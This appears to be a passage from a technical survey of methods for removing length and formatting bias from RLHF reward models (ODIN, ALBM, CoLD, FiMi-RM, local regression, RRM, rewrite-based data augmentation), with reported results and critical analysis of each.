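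The main model still kept most of its length bias. The Pearson correlation between its scores and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for the reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. PPO outputs with the Alpaca model averaged 586 tokens, compared with 689 under the ordinary reward model. Human judges preferred the new policy to ordinary PPO, with a score of 57% when ties count as half a win. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

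Li and colleagues consider this approach usable only for biases that a single number can express, but that seems too narrow. The small model's input is a blurred version of the whole response, not its length as a number, so the model could in principle also learn a preference for lists or stock phrases. However, developers have little control over what it learns.

### Fitting a curve to length

Huang and colleagues estimate b directly from scores that a finished reward model has already given. Their method needs no new labels or retraining, and it takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses. In its basic form, it estimates the length term for a response as the average score of all responses of similar length. The main version replaces that average with a local regression known as LOWESS:

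1. Collect the length and score of every response in the dataset.
2. For the response to be corrected, find the fraction f of the dataset closest to it in length.
3. Give each of these neighbours the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length from the response and D is the distance of the farthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway out gets a weight of 0.67, and one nine-tenths of the way out gets 0.02.
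4. Fit a straight line to the weighted neighbours and read off its value at the response's own length.
5. Repeat the fit several times, reducing the weight of responses that lie far from the curve. Those more than six times the median distance away drop out altogether.
6. Subtract the final fitted value from the response's score.

Each response gets its own line, so the fitted values together form a curve that can follow a nonlinear relationship between length and reward. No single straight line could fit a reward that peaks at 300 tokens, like the one in the earlier example, but a local fit with a narrow enough window could remove the peak.

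The method assumes that the dataset contains enough responses around each length and that the bias changes gradually with length. It also makes a much stronger assumption, that true quality does not depend on length on average. If longer answers in the dataset really are better, subtracting the curve removes some of the score that reflects quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues give the example of prompts that ask for conciseness, where length and quality are related by design. For such cases, they multiply the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it, so that a user can remove more or less than the full estimate.

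On RewardBench, the method raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.9 points. Applying a fixed penalty before the method increased the average gain to 3.1 points. A few models got worse, by about one point at most. The average size of the rank correlation with length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, though Huang and colleagues measured this on the same data they used for the fit.

Some of the improvement on RewardBench comes from its correct answers tending to be shorter. Always picking the shorter response is right on 60% of its pairs, and on 90% in its hardest chat category. The largest average gain came with γ set to 1.4, which removes more than the whole estimated length bias and leaves the reward models scoring short answers higher.

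Two further tests do not have this problem. The first measured how far a language model could change its win rate only by following an instruction to be detailed or concise. Across eight reward models with a strong length bias, this measure was 9–12% after local regression and 12–38% after the fixed penalty. In the second test, Huang and colleagues used corrected scores to choose the preference pairs for DPO, with two language models and two reward models for each. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which adjust for the judge's bias toward longer answers, were 7 to 10 points higher than after DPO with uncorrected scores, and answers were 15–24% shorter.

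A straight line would apparently have given most of this improvement. On RewardBench, the average gain stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points as the window width f varied from 0.1 to 1, and wide windows, which make the curve nearly straight, did slightly better than narrow ones. For two of the DPO combinations, a fixed penalty (a straight line with an untuned slope) raised the win rate by 7.4 and 4.7 points, roughly 70–80% of the 9.5 and 6.8 points gained with local regression. The main practical advantage of local regression seems to be that it adapts to each reward model's scale without requiring a choice of α.

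The same procedure works for other measurable features. Huang and colleagues applied it to the number of headers, lists and bold passages and gained 1.9 points on RewardBench. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.6 points, more than formatting alone but less than length alone. They suggest the combined gain was smaller than for length alone because the two features may be correlated and because the method gives differences in each equal weight when it looks for neighbours.

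### The 2026 re-test

Lamparth and colleagues tested the local regression on five reward models, four of them recent and strong and the fifth an older, smaller one built on DeBERTa. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. For each prompt, they used a small Llama model to generate 64 answers, then selected each reward model's highest-scoring answer before and after the correction. They fitted the curves on one group of prompts and measured the results on another. They used a window of one third of the data and set γ to 1, which removes exactly the estimated bias.

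Over responses to all AlpacaEval prompts together, the correction worked almost perfectly. The average size of the Pearson coefficient between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and there the results were quite different:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate against uncorrected choice, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
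|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

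After the correction, all four strong reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, the same four had shown almost no length preference, and the correction made each of them prefer longer solutions. Only the older model, which had started with the strongest bias, became less biased on both sets.

The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. Length-controlled win rates improved significantly for two reward models, worsened significantly for two and did not change measurably for one. Lamparth and colleagues call the two declines failures, relying as much on the within-prompt correlations as on the win rate because the win rate can respond to changes in length. On GSM8K, one model lost 3.6 points of accuracy and another gained 0.4. Average accuracy across all five fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

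Differences between prompts could explain why the correction went wrong. Suppose two answers to prompt A are 100 and 200 tokens long and both score 2, while two answers to prompt B are 300 and 400 tokens long and both score 4. Within each prompt, length does not affect the score. A line fitted to all four points still rises by 0.8 points per 100 tokens, and subtracting it makes the longer answer to each prompt score 0.8 points lower than the shorter one. A trend like this would account for the negative correlations on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K the trend may run the other way, because harder problems need longer solutions and may get lower scores. Subtracting the line would then raise the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones.

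The correction could fit a curve, and a more flexible curve through the same pooled data would have followed the same misleading trend. The failure is therefore not an example of the weakness that Li and colleagues attribute to linear methods. Lamparth and colleagues recommend estimating the length term so that raising or lowering all the scores for one prompt does not affect it. In the example, subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the line would give a slope of zero, so the correction would leave the scores unchanged. This would not help where the direction of the length preference varies between prompts.

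The results also conflict with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that their method barely alters reward models with little bias. They judged bias by the correlation across the whole dataset. Within prompts, the correction moved Skywork Qwen 0.6B's correlation on AlpacaEval from only 0.088 to −0.228. The re-test is still compatible with the large gains in the earlier DPO experiments, because those used older reward models that Huang and colleagues had selected for strong length bias.

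Lamparth and colleagues did not vary γ, so the re-test cannot show whether a weaker correction would have avoided the losses. They propose trying a range of strengths whenever a correction lowers quality. If removing part of the term improves the policy but removing all of it makes the policy worse, the correction was too strong. If every strength makes the policy worse, the term probably contained real information about quality, and no value of γ will separate that information from the bias.

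## Training the score to be uncorrelated with length or format

The corrections in the previous section mostly subtract a length term from a trained reward model's score. A developer can instead add a penalty to the reward model's training loss so that it learns scores that don't rise or fall with length. *ODIN* made this approach well known in 2024. Later methods applied its Pearson correlation penalty to formatting, to prompts that call for different lengths, and to steps in mathematical solutions, and one replaced the linear relationship that Pearson correlation measures with a curve.

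### How ODIN splits the score

A reward model usually ends in one linear layer, or head, which multiplies the network's final features h by a list of weights W to give a single number. Chen and colleagues added a second head. The same features then give a quality score, r_Q = W_Q · h, and a length score, r_L = W_L · h, at almost no extra cost. Training combines three losses and a safeguard:

1. **Preference loss.** The sum of the two scores has to fit the annotators' choices: −log σ[(r_Q + r_L) for the chosen response − (r_Q + r_L) for the rejected one]. Used alone, this would leave the same ambiguity as the product of experts over which part absorbs the length bonus.
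2. **Length loss.** This is |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the Pearson coefficient across a training batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a correlation of 1. Because of the absolute value, a preference for short answers costs as much as a preference for long ones.
3. **Orthogonality loss.** This is |W_Q · W_L|, which is zero when the two heads read perpendicular directions in the feature space. It can't separate the scores without the length loss. If two features always have the same value, a head that reads only the first and a head that reads only the second have perpendicular weights but identical outputs.
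4. **Weight normalisation.** Setting W_Q to zero would minimise the length and orthogonality losses without teaching the quality head anything. Chen and colleagues therefore normalise both sets of weights before computing the scores.

After training, they discard the length head and use r_Q as the reward.

The length loss resolves the ambiguity only for the linear part of the bias. A length score whose correlation with length is exactly 1 is a linear function of length. If annotators' preference for longer responses levels off, as in the earlier example, a linear function can't represent all of it. The preference loss is then lower if the quality score includes the remainder, which the Pearson penalty can't detect.

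The formula also worsens the earlier problem with pooled correlations. As the paper writes it, the loss computes one correlation among the chosen responses in a batch and another among the rejected ones, so it hardly ever compares two responses to the same prompt. Both correlations can be zero even if the chosen response in every pair is 100 tokens longer and scores one point higher than the rejected one.

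### What the penalty removed and what it left

Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on 22,065 OpenAssistant pairs. On the test set, ODIN's quality score had a Pearson correlation of −0.03 with length. Training penalised only the Pearson correlation, but the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations were also near zero, at 0.006 and 0.008. The ordinary reward model's Kendall correlation was 0.422. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, and it did not fall without the orthogonality loss.

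Splitting accuracy by length shows a smaller change. ODIN matched the annotators on 82.4% of pairs where they chose the longer response and 45.4% where they chose the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%, so the gap narrowed from 47.5 points to 37. Since annotators chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, these accuracies imply that ODIN preferred it in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

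A score with no overall correlation with length can thus still favour the longer response in nearly three pairs out of four. Part of the reason may be that longer answers in this dataset are often better, so a model that scores content would also favour them. It could even favour them more often than the annotators did, because a reward model always ranks the likelier winner first. If the longer answer had a 66% chance of being preferred in each pair, the most accurate model would rank it first in all of them.

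The gap could also come from the weaknesses in the length loss. The quality score may still rise with length among responses to the same prompt, or rise among short answers and fall among long ones. Within-prompt correlations would help separate these explanations from a real difference in quality, but the paper does not report them.

Annotator bias toward padded answers can't explain the accuracy gap. A model that ignored length would disagree with biased annotators mainly on pairs where they chose the padded answer, so it would be less accurate when the chosen response was longer. The observed accuracy is higher on those pairs.

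### Policies trained with ODIN

Judges can favour long answers too, so Chen and colleagues compared the best results at each answer length. To find these, they ran reinforcement learning with many combinations of settings and plotted each policy's result against its average answer length. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the starting model's answers, judging each pair in both orders.

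ODIN gave better results than the ordinary reward model wherever answers averaged at least 210 tokens (the starting model averaged 220), under both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. It did so even though the baselines used more computing power and included runs with a length penalty or a cap on the reward. Eight college students compared policies of similar length and preferred ODIN's to those trained with the length penalty at all three lengths tested, by a margin that grew with length, though their instructions listed brevity among the criteria. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, policies of equal length scored within about a point of each other.

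Deducting a fixed amount per token from the ordinary reward also improved results, but by less than ODIN did, although Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with the deduction. They suggest that ODIN did better because it also removed rank correlations, while the deduction removes only linear correlation. This explanation seems incomplete, because ODIN's own penalty is linear. A more basic difference is that ODIN's network can change which features it uses during training, whereas a deduction doesn't change how the reward model scores content.

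### Bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to formatting. To measure the bias, they took 200 responses with a given format and paired each with a copy that had only the format removed. A reward model with no bias toward that format should score the formatted version higher about half the time.

Many existing models were far from neutral. FsfairX, an open reward model, preferred the bold version in 95.5% of pairs and the list in 68.5%, but the version with emojis in only 15%. A version of FsfairX that other researchers had fine-tuned on data designed to remove several biases, but not format bias, still preferred bold text in 77.5% of pairs, and its preference for lists had risen to 84%. This supports the criticism of methods that correct only selected biases.

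A small amount of data is enough to create a format bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing the formats from UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4's ratings of model responses. A reward model trained on the remainder preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51%. They then added pairs in which the formatted version of a response beat the plain one. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold text rose to 88%. With 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, the model preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%. They used more list pairs because the bias towards bold text dominated when the amounts were equal.

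For the debiasing test, they kept the formatted responses in the UltraFeedback data. The ordinary reward model now preferred bold text in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%. The paper says the setup otherwise matched the previous experiment, and Li and colleagues, who reuse these results, take the training data to include the added 0.7% and 1.4%. The bias therefore comes at least partly from formatted responses already in UltraFeedback.

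Zhang and colleagues trained two heads as in ODIN, replacing length with the number of bold words or list items. This created a problem that length does not, because few responses contain bold text. If 2% of responses do, a batch of 128 will contain none about 8% of the time, and an average batch will contain only two or three. The Pearson coefficient is then undefined or depends on a handful of responses. They therefore grouped pairs by whether they contain the format and skipped the penalty for batches without it.

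| Training method | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Delete pairs containing either format | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Penalty for bold text, ordinary batches | 53.5% | not reported | 72.7% |
| Penalty for bold text, grouped batches | 52.5% | not reported | 84.7% |
| Penalties for both, grouped batches | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |

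The last column is the average of the four RewardBench categories, after Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs in which only one response had the format. Deleting the formatted pairs reduced the bias as much as the penalties did, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by six points. With ordinary batches, the penalty for bold text lowered accuracy by almost 12 points. Grouping the batches restored all of the lost accuracy, so most of the loss came from how the method estimated the correlation.

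With 200 pairs, a neutral model's result would typically vary by about 3.5 points, so neither 50.5% nor 53.0% is clearly different from no preference. A linear method therefore removed two biases together without lowering average accuracy. The test is stronger evidence than a low correlation because only the format changes within each pair.

This test is still an easy case for a linear method, because most of the bias lies in whether a response has the format at all, and for a yes/no attribute, zero correlation guarantees equal average scores for responses with and without it. The test could hardly reveal the curved dependence that Li and colleagues say Pearson penalties miss, and their non-linear method does about equally well on it (51.2% and 52.0%). It also does not check whether bold text and lists together earn a bonus that neither earns alone.

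Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward model, so it is unclear whether a policy would have learned to exploit another format. This matters because, with the uncorrected models, a policy trained in rounds on its own newly scored answers came to use bold text and lists much more than one trained once on a fixed set of answers. Beyond these tests, the researchers used the corrected model only to rank eight language models. All four Llama-based models fell in the ranking, while the four built on Claude or GPT-4 rose.

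### When a prompt calls for a long answer

A penalty that aims for zero correlation assumes that length should not matter. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this is the wrong target, because people want detailed answers to some questions and brief answers to others. In their examples, a request for an explanation simple enough for a five-year-old calls for detail, and a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for brevity.

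Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt:

score = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

Suppose the length score is 2 for a 400-token answer and 1 for a 200-token one. If w is 0.8 for a request for an explanation, length adds 0.8 points more to the longer answer's score than to the shorter one's. If w is 0.1 for a factual question, the difference is only 0.1. Training uses ODIN's length and orthogonality losses, plus preference losses on the combined score and on each of the two original heads. The additions make scoring 0.75% slower.

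Bu and colleagues trained on WebGPT and compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and their own version of ODIN. The first three rows of the table are for Vicuna-7B. The correlations are Spearman correlations between score and length.

| Test | Accuracy: ordinary | ODIN | ALBM | Correlation: ordinary | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 62.2% | 57.9% | 63.2% | 0.51 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
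| Anthropic dialogues | 63.4% | 63.1% | 65.1% | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.4% | 59.1% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B as base model | 64.5% | 60.2% | 63.3% | 0.44 | −0.13 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna-13B as base model | 63.3% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

ODIN does much worse here than in its original tests, losing 4.3 points of accuracy on WebGPT compared with 0.9 on OpenAssistant. The dataset may be part of the reason. After Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT by length, their reward model was barely better than guessing, which suggests that a model of this size can learn little from the data besides length. The correlation also doesn't always stay near zero. It rises to 0.23 on the Anthropic dialogues, which the reward model had not trained on, and with Vicuna-13B the penalty hardly reduces it.

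ALBM is more accurate than ODIN in every row, but beats the ordinary reward model in only two of the five. It also keeps more of the correlation with length than ODIN does in most rows. The method should do this if the remaining preference for length is justified, but we can't tell from the correlations whether it is.

To support their argument, Bu and colleagues report failure rates on "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data. The appendix groups pairs by which response won, so a pair counts as length-sensitive if the annotator chose the longer response, even if the question needed only a few words. ODIN fails on 45% of the length-sensitive pairs, against 19% for the ordinary model and 30% for ALBM. Any method that stops favouring long answers will fail more often on these pairs, so ODIN's higher failure rate does not show that it misjudges responses to prompts that need long answers.

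In a more direct test, Bu and colleagues took pairs from four Reddit forums covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The ordinary model was highly sensitive to these edits in every forum, and ODIN was much less so. ALBM's sensitivity varied between forums in roughly the same way as the correlation between length and human ratings. This is encouraging, though four forums are a small sample for detecting such a pattern.

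After PPO, answers averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward, 206 with ODIN and 228 with ALBM. GPT-4o compared the ODIN and ALBM policies' answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward. ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, while ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%. These results were not adjusted for length, so ALBM's longer answers may account for some of its advantage over ODIN.

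The harder problem is that the prompt head trains on the same preference pairs as the rest of the reward model, with no separate label for prompts that need detail. If annotators prefer longer legal answers, the head can learn to value length there, whether they prefer them for useful detail or because padding impresses them. ALBM can therefore preserve differences in how much annotators favour length, but it can't separate the justified differences from the unjustified ones.

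### Step-by-step scores in mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps without changing the reasoning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model write wordier versions. The longer versions received higher scores. The objection to removing the effect of length is weaker here, because padding can't make a step more correct. They acknowledge, however, that an extremely short step may leave out necessary reasoning.

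CoLD trains the process reward model alongside a bias estimator, a second network that receives the step with random noise added, as in Shen and colleagues' method. A penalty proportional to the squared Pearson coefficient pushes the first model's scores away from correlation with length, and a matching bonus pushes the estimator's output towards it. When choosing between solutions, CoLD uses

corrected score = (r − c) × σ(b) − α × length

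where r is the step's original score, b is the estimator's output, and c and α are constants. CoLD thus combines the Pearson penalty with a learned bias term and a fixed price per token.

Zheng and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from Llama-3-70B and chose the one whose worst step had the highest score. Average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 tokens to 258. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for each of two weaker models.

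The Pearson penalty accounts for at most a modest part of the gain. Training the estimator separately, without the Pearson penalty, still gave 60.1%, and the length penalty alone gave 58.2%. The first comparison does not isolate the Pearson penalty, because it also changes whether the two networks train together. ALBM, which Zheng and colleagues adapted as a baseline, chose longer solutions than the uncorrected model and was less accurate with all three solution generators. Its prompt-dependent length bonus, designed for chat, evidently does not transfer well to judging individual steps.

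### Penalising correlation with a curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, keep the Pearson penalty but stop assuming that the score follows a straight line. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias, for about half of the training steps.
2. Train a small network that receives only a response's length and outputs a predicted score. Its loss rewards a high Pearson coefficient between its prediction and the reward model's actual score, so it learns the shape of the relationship between score and length.
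3. Continue training the reward model with the usual preference loss plus |ρ(score, predicted score)|. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so that the curve keeps up as the scores change.

In the earlier example, where the score peaks at 300 tokens, ODIN's penalty would have no effect, but the small network could learn the peak, and its predictions would then have a correlation of 1 with the scores. If the network always fitted perfectly, reducing this correlation to zero would make the average score the same at every length, though the spread of scores could still differ between lengths.

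Zhao and colleagues started from two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and trained them on Anthropic's dialogues. With Qwen, the fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and in places falls slightly. The shape resembles the earlier example of a bias that levels off.

The curve tracks average scores across different prompts, so it does not show how much of the rise is bias. Very short replies may score low because they say too little. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length. If they do, zero correlation would be the wrong target for a curve too.

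Two tests compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, a fixed length penalty and ODIN. In one, each reward model chose the best of eight answers. In the other, each relabelled 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Qwen, best-of-8 | Gemma, best-of-8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
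| Ordinary | 68.3% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

FiMi-RM scores highest in every column, 1.2 to 3.3 points above ODIN. Its answers were also the shortest in three of the four tests. In the fourth, best-of-8 with Qwen, they averaged 543 characters to ODIN's 512. In a separate test with GRPO, where the policy can learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward, the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.8% with the ordinary reward model to 67.4% with FiMi-RM, and answers were 22% shorter. That test did not include ODIN or the length penalty.

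Accuracy on held-out preference pairs changed little overall but became much more even:

| Reward model | Qwen: all pairs | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter | Gemma: all pairs | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
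| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM was 0.4 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model with Qwen and 0.9 points more accurate with Gemma. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop with Qwen to the model no longer favoring longer responses, since the longer response was the preferred one in 58% of the test pairs.

These results also help explain the gap that ODIN left in its original tests. ODIN again leaves a large gap between the two kinds of pairs, 19 points with Qwen and 20 with Gemma. FiMi-RM reduces the gap to 8 and 3 points, and its overall accuracy is less than half a point lower than ODIN's. At least on this dataset, most of the preference for longer responses that remained after ODIN was not needed to predict the annotators' choices.

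The curve may not have made the difference. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the small network with a straight line, ax + b. A Pearson coefficient has the same size whether it is computed with length or with a straight line in length, so this version just penalizes linear correlation with length. In the best-of-8 test with Qwen, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 71.7%, compared with 72.6% for the full method. The paper gives the ordinary model's result as 68.25% in one table and 69.25% in another, so the straight line achieved between 72% and 79% of the full method's improvement. A fixed penalty achieved a similar share in Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments with local regression.

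Other flexible curves did no better than the straight line. Two alternative neural networks had win rates of 71.4% and 71.2%, and a polynomial had 67.1%, below the uncorrected model. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the sampling error on a single win rate is around 1.5 points, so the order of the closest results could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues did not test the straight-line version with Gemma, where FiMi-RM's lead over ODIN in best-of-8 was larger.

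## Changing the preference pairs the reward model learns from

*ODIN* and its successors add a penalty to the loss. Other methods instead change the training data, on the view that it is the source of the bias. If longer responses win too often, a developer can delete some of the pairs in which they win, or add pairs whose responses differ in length or quality but not both. The reward model then trains with its usual loss.

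Changing the preference pairs does not require a correlation coefficient, so the method can address a bias of any shape. A reward model whose score peaks at 300 tokens may show little Pearson correlation between score and length, but it will still score 100-token and 300-token versions of the same answer differently. A training pair made from the two versions exposes this difference. The method depends on whether developers can make such pairs and know which attributes to vary.

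### Balancing and filtering

The simplest approach is to delete pairs until long and short responses win equally often. Singhal and colleagues found that balancing length this way can make the reward model less accurate, and Zhang and colleagues found the same for formatting. Developers with more data can be more selective. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes one project that selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million and trained reward models with unusually little length and format bias.

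Training on balanced pairs can produce a bias, even with unlimited data. Suppose that in half of the pairs the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and three points better, and in the other half it is 100 tokens shorter and one point better, so the average length difference is zero. A reward model that scores only quality has an average loss of 0.18. If it also deducts one point per 100 tokens, the score difference becomes two points in every pair and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore produces a bias towards short answers.

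Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call this effect correlation leakage. They analysed DPO with scores linear in a response's features, which has the same loss as a linear Bradley-Terry reward model. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because chosen responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with quality across pairs. More data from the same source fixes neither problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating a model's factual knowledge, cancels the average difference in style but acknowledges that leakage can remain.

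If longer answers tend to be better, annotators who judge only quality will choose the longer one more often. A reward model that could measure quality perfectly would learn no length bias from these choices, provided they follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often would teach it a bias against length. This may partly explain why some of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, which were trained on curated data, give lower scores to verbose correct answers.

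### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds pairs instead of deleting them, without naming any bias. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. In this graph, the prompt and the two responses determine a "contextual signal", which is how well each response meets the request. The responses alone determine an "artifact", which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. The preference label should depend only on the signal, but ordinary preference data may not show whether it also depends on the artifact, because the signal and the artifact can vary together.

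To separate them, Liu and colleagues take each prompt's two responses and borrow four more from two randomly chosen examples. Six responses make 15 pairs:

| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 | Annotators' choice |
| One written for this prompt, one borrowed | 8 | The response written for this prompt wins |
| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

If chosen responses in the original data often use bold text, the borrowed responses will often use it too, but they are now the rejected ones. In the eight mixed pairs, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same pool, so on average they have the same length and format.

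Most of the new pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60% of the original pairs, and the expanded dataset was much closer to an even split.

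Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The hardest chat category gained 14 points, while reasoning lost four. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on pairs that each reward model had labelled:

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| *ODIN* | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
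| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

*ODIN*, which corrects only length, achieves most of RRM's length-controlled gain over the ordinary model. RRM's advantage is larger in the raw win rate. The ties add very little. RRM also trained on more than three times as many pairs as the ordinary model, so some of its gain may come from the extra training.

A test with a planted bias gives better evidence that the method works on attributes nobody has named. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added it at random to candidate answers for best-of-N selection. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than RRM did.

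The causal graph sorts features by whether they depend on the prompt, not by whether they matter. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief depends on the prompt, so the graph treats it as signal, and borrowed responses can't correct a reward model that gives it higher scores. The graph also treats clear writing as an artifact, because clarity hardly depends on the prompt.

### One answer and two rewrites

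Developers can target an attribute more precisely by editing a response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model generate such edits, guided by a predefined causal graph of answer attributes. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) focuses on length and uses two kinds of rewrite, one that changes the length but keeps the meaning and one that damages the content but keeps the length.

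The invented example below applies both to an answer to the question "Why should I rinse rice before cooking it?" The reward model adds 0.8 points for length.

| Version | Text | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Rinsing washes off loose starch, so the cooked grains don't stick together. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Long answer | Many cooks like to rinse their rice before they cook it. Rinsing removes the starch, and removing the starch is the reason why many cooks like to do it. | 0.6 | 1.4 |
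| Long answer, shortened | Many cooks rinse rice before cooking because doing so removes the starch. | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long answer, damaged | Many cooks like to rinse their rice before they cook it. Rinsing thickens the starch, and thickening the starch is the reason why many cooks like to do it. | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The reward model prefers the long answer to the short one, but when the long answer is cut to the same length, the model prefers the short one. Kim and colleagues take this flip as a sign of length bias and add a training pair in which the short answer beats the shortened one. The model already scores the short answer 0.4 higher, so the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.51. Training on the pair widens this gap, and it can do so only through quality because the two answers are equally long.

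In the second new pair, the long answer is chosen and its damaged copy is rejected. Their scores differ by 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The length bonus appears in both scores and cancels, so training can again reduce the loss only through the content. Training on the original pair, where the long answer is chosen, would increase the length bonus.

In this simple model, though, training on equal-length pairs like these two neither creates a length bonus nor directly reduces an existing one.

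Kim and colleagues sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to write about 945,000 variants. They diagnosed length bias in a pair when more than half of the same-meaning variants flipped a reference reward model's preference, which happened for 47% of the pairs. From these they built 412,286 training pairs to fine-tune reward models with three billion parameters.

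They tested the result on pairs from Chatbot Arena where people had preferred a much shorter response. The original reward model agreed with people on only 24.9% of them. Full fine-tuning raised agreement to 49.3%, while their version of *ODIN* reached 46.3%. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights left agreement at 24.8%, which is consistent with the new pairs doing little to directly correct an existing bias.

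An accuracy of 49.3% is what guessing would give. On the first version of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, all the reward models averaged between 48.6% and 50.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm general performance, but these models scored so close to chance that there was little performance to harm.

PPO with the fine-tuned reward model raised the length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat from 19.0% to 37.2% and made answers 45% shorter. The raw win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, so the length adjustment doesn't account for all of the improvement.

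### Pairs that should tie

The rice example contains a pair that Kim and colleagues leave out, which compares the long answer with its shortened version. The two answers are equally good, so the whole score difference of 0.8 comes from length. Moya and colleagues propose training on such ties and choosing the winner of each at random.

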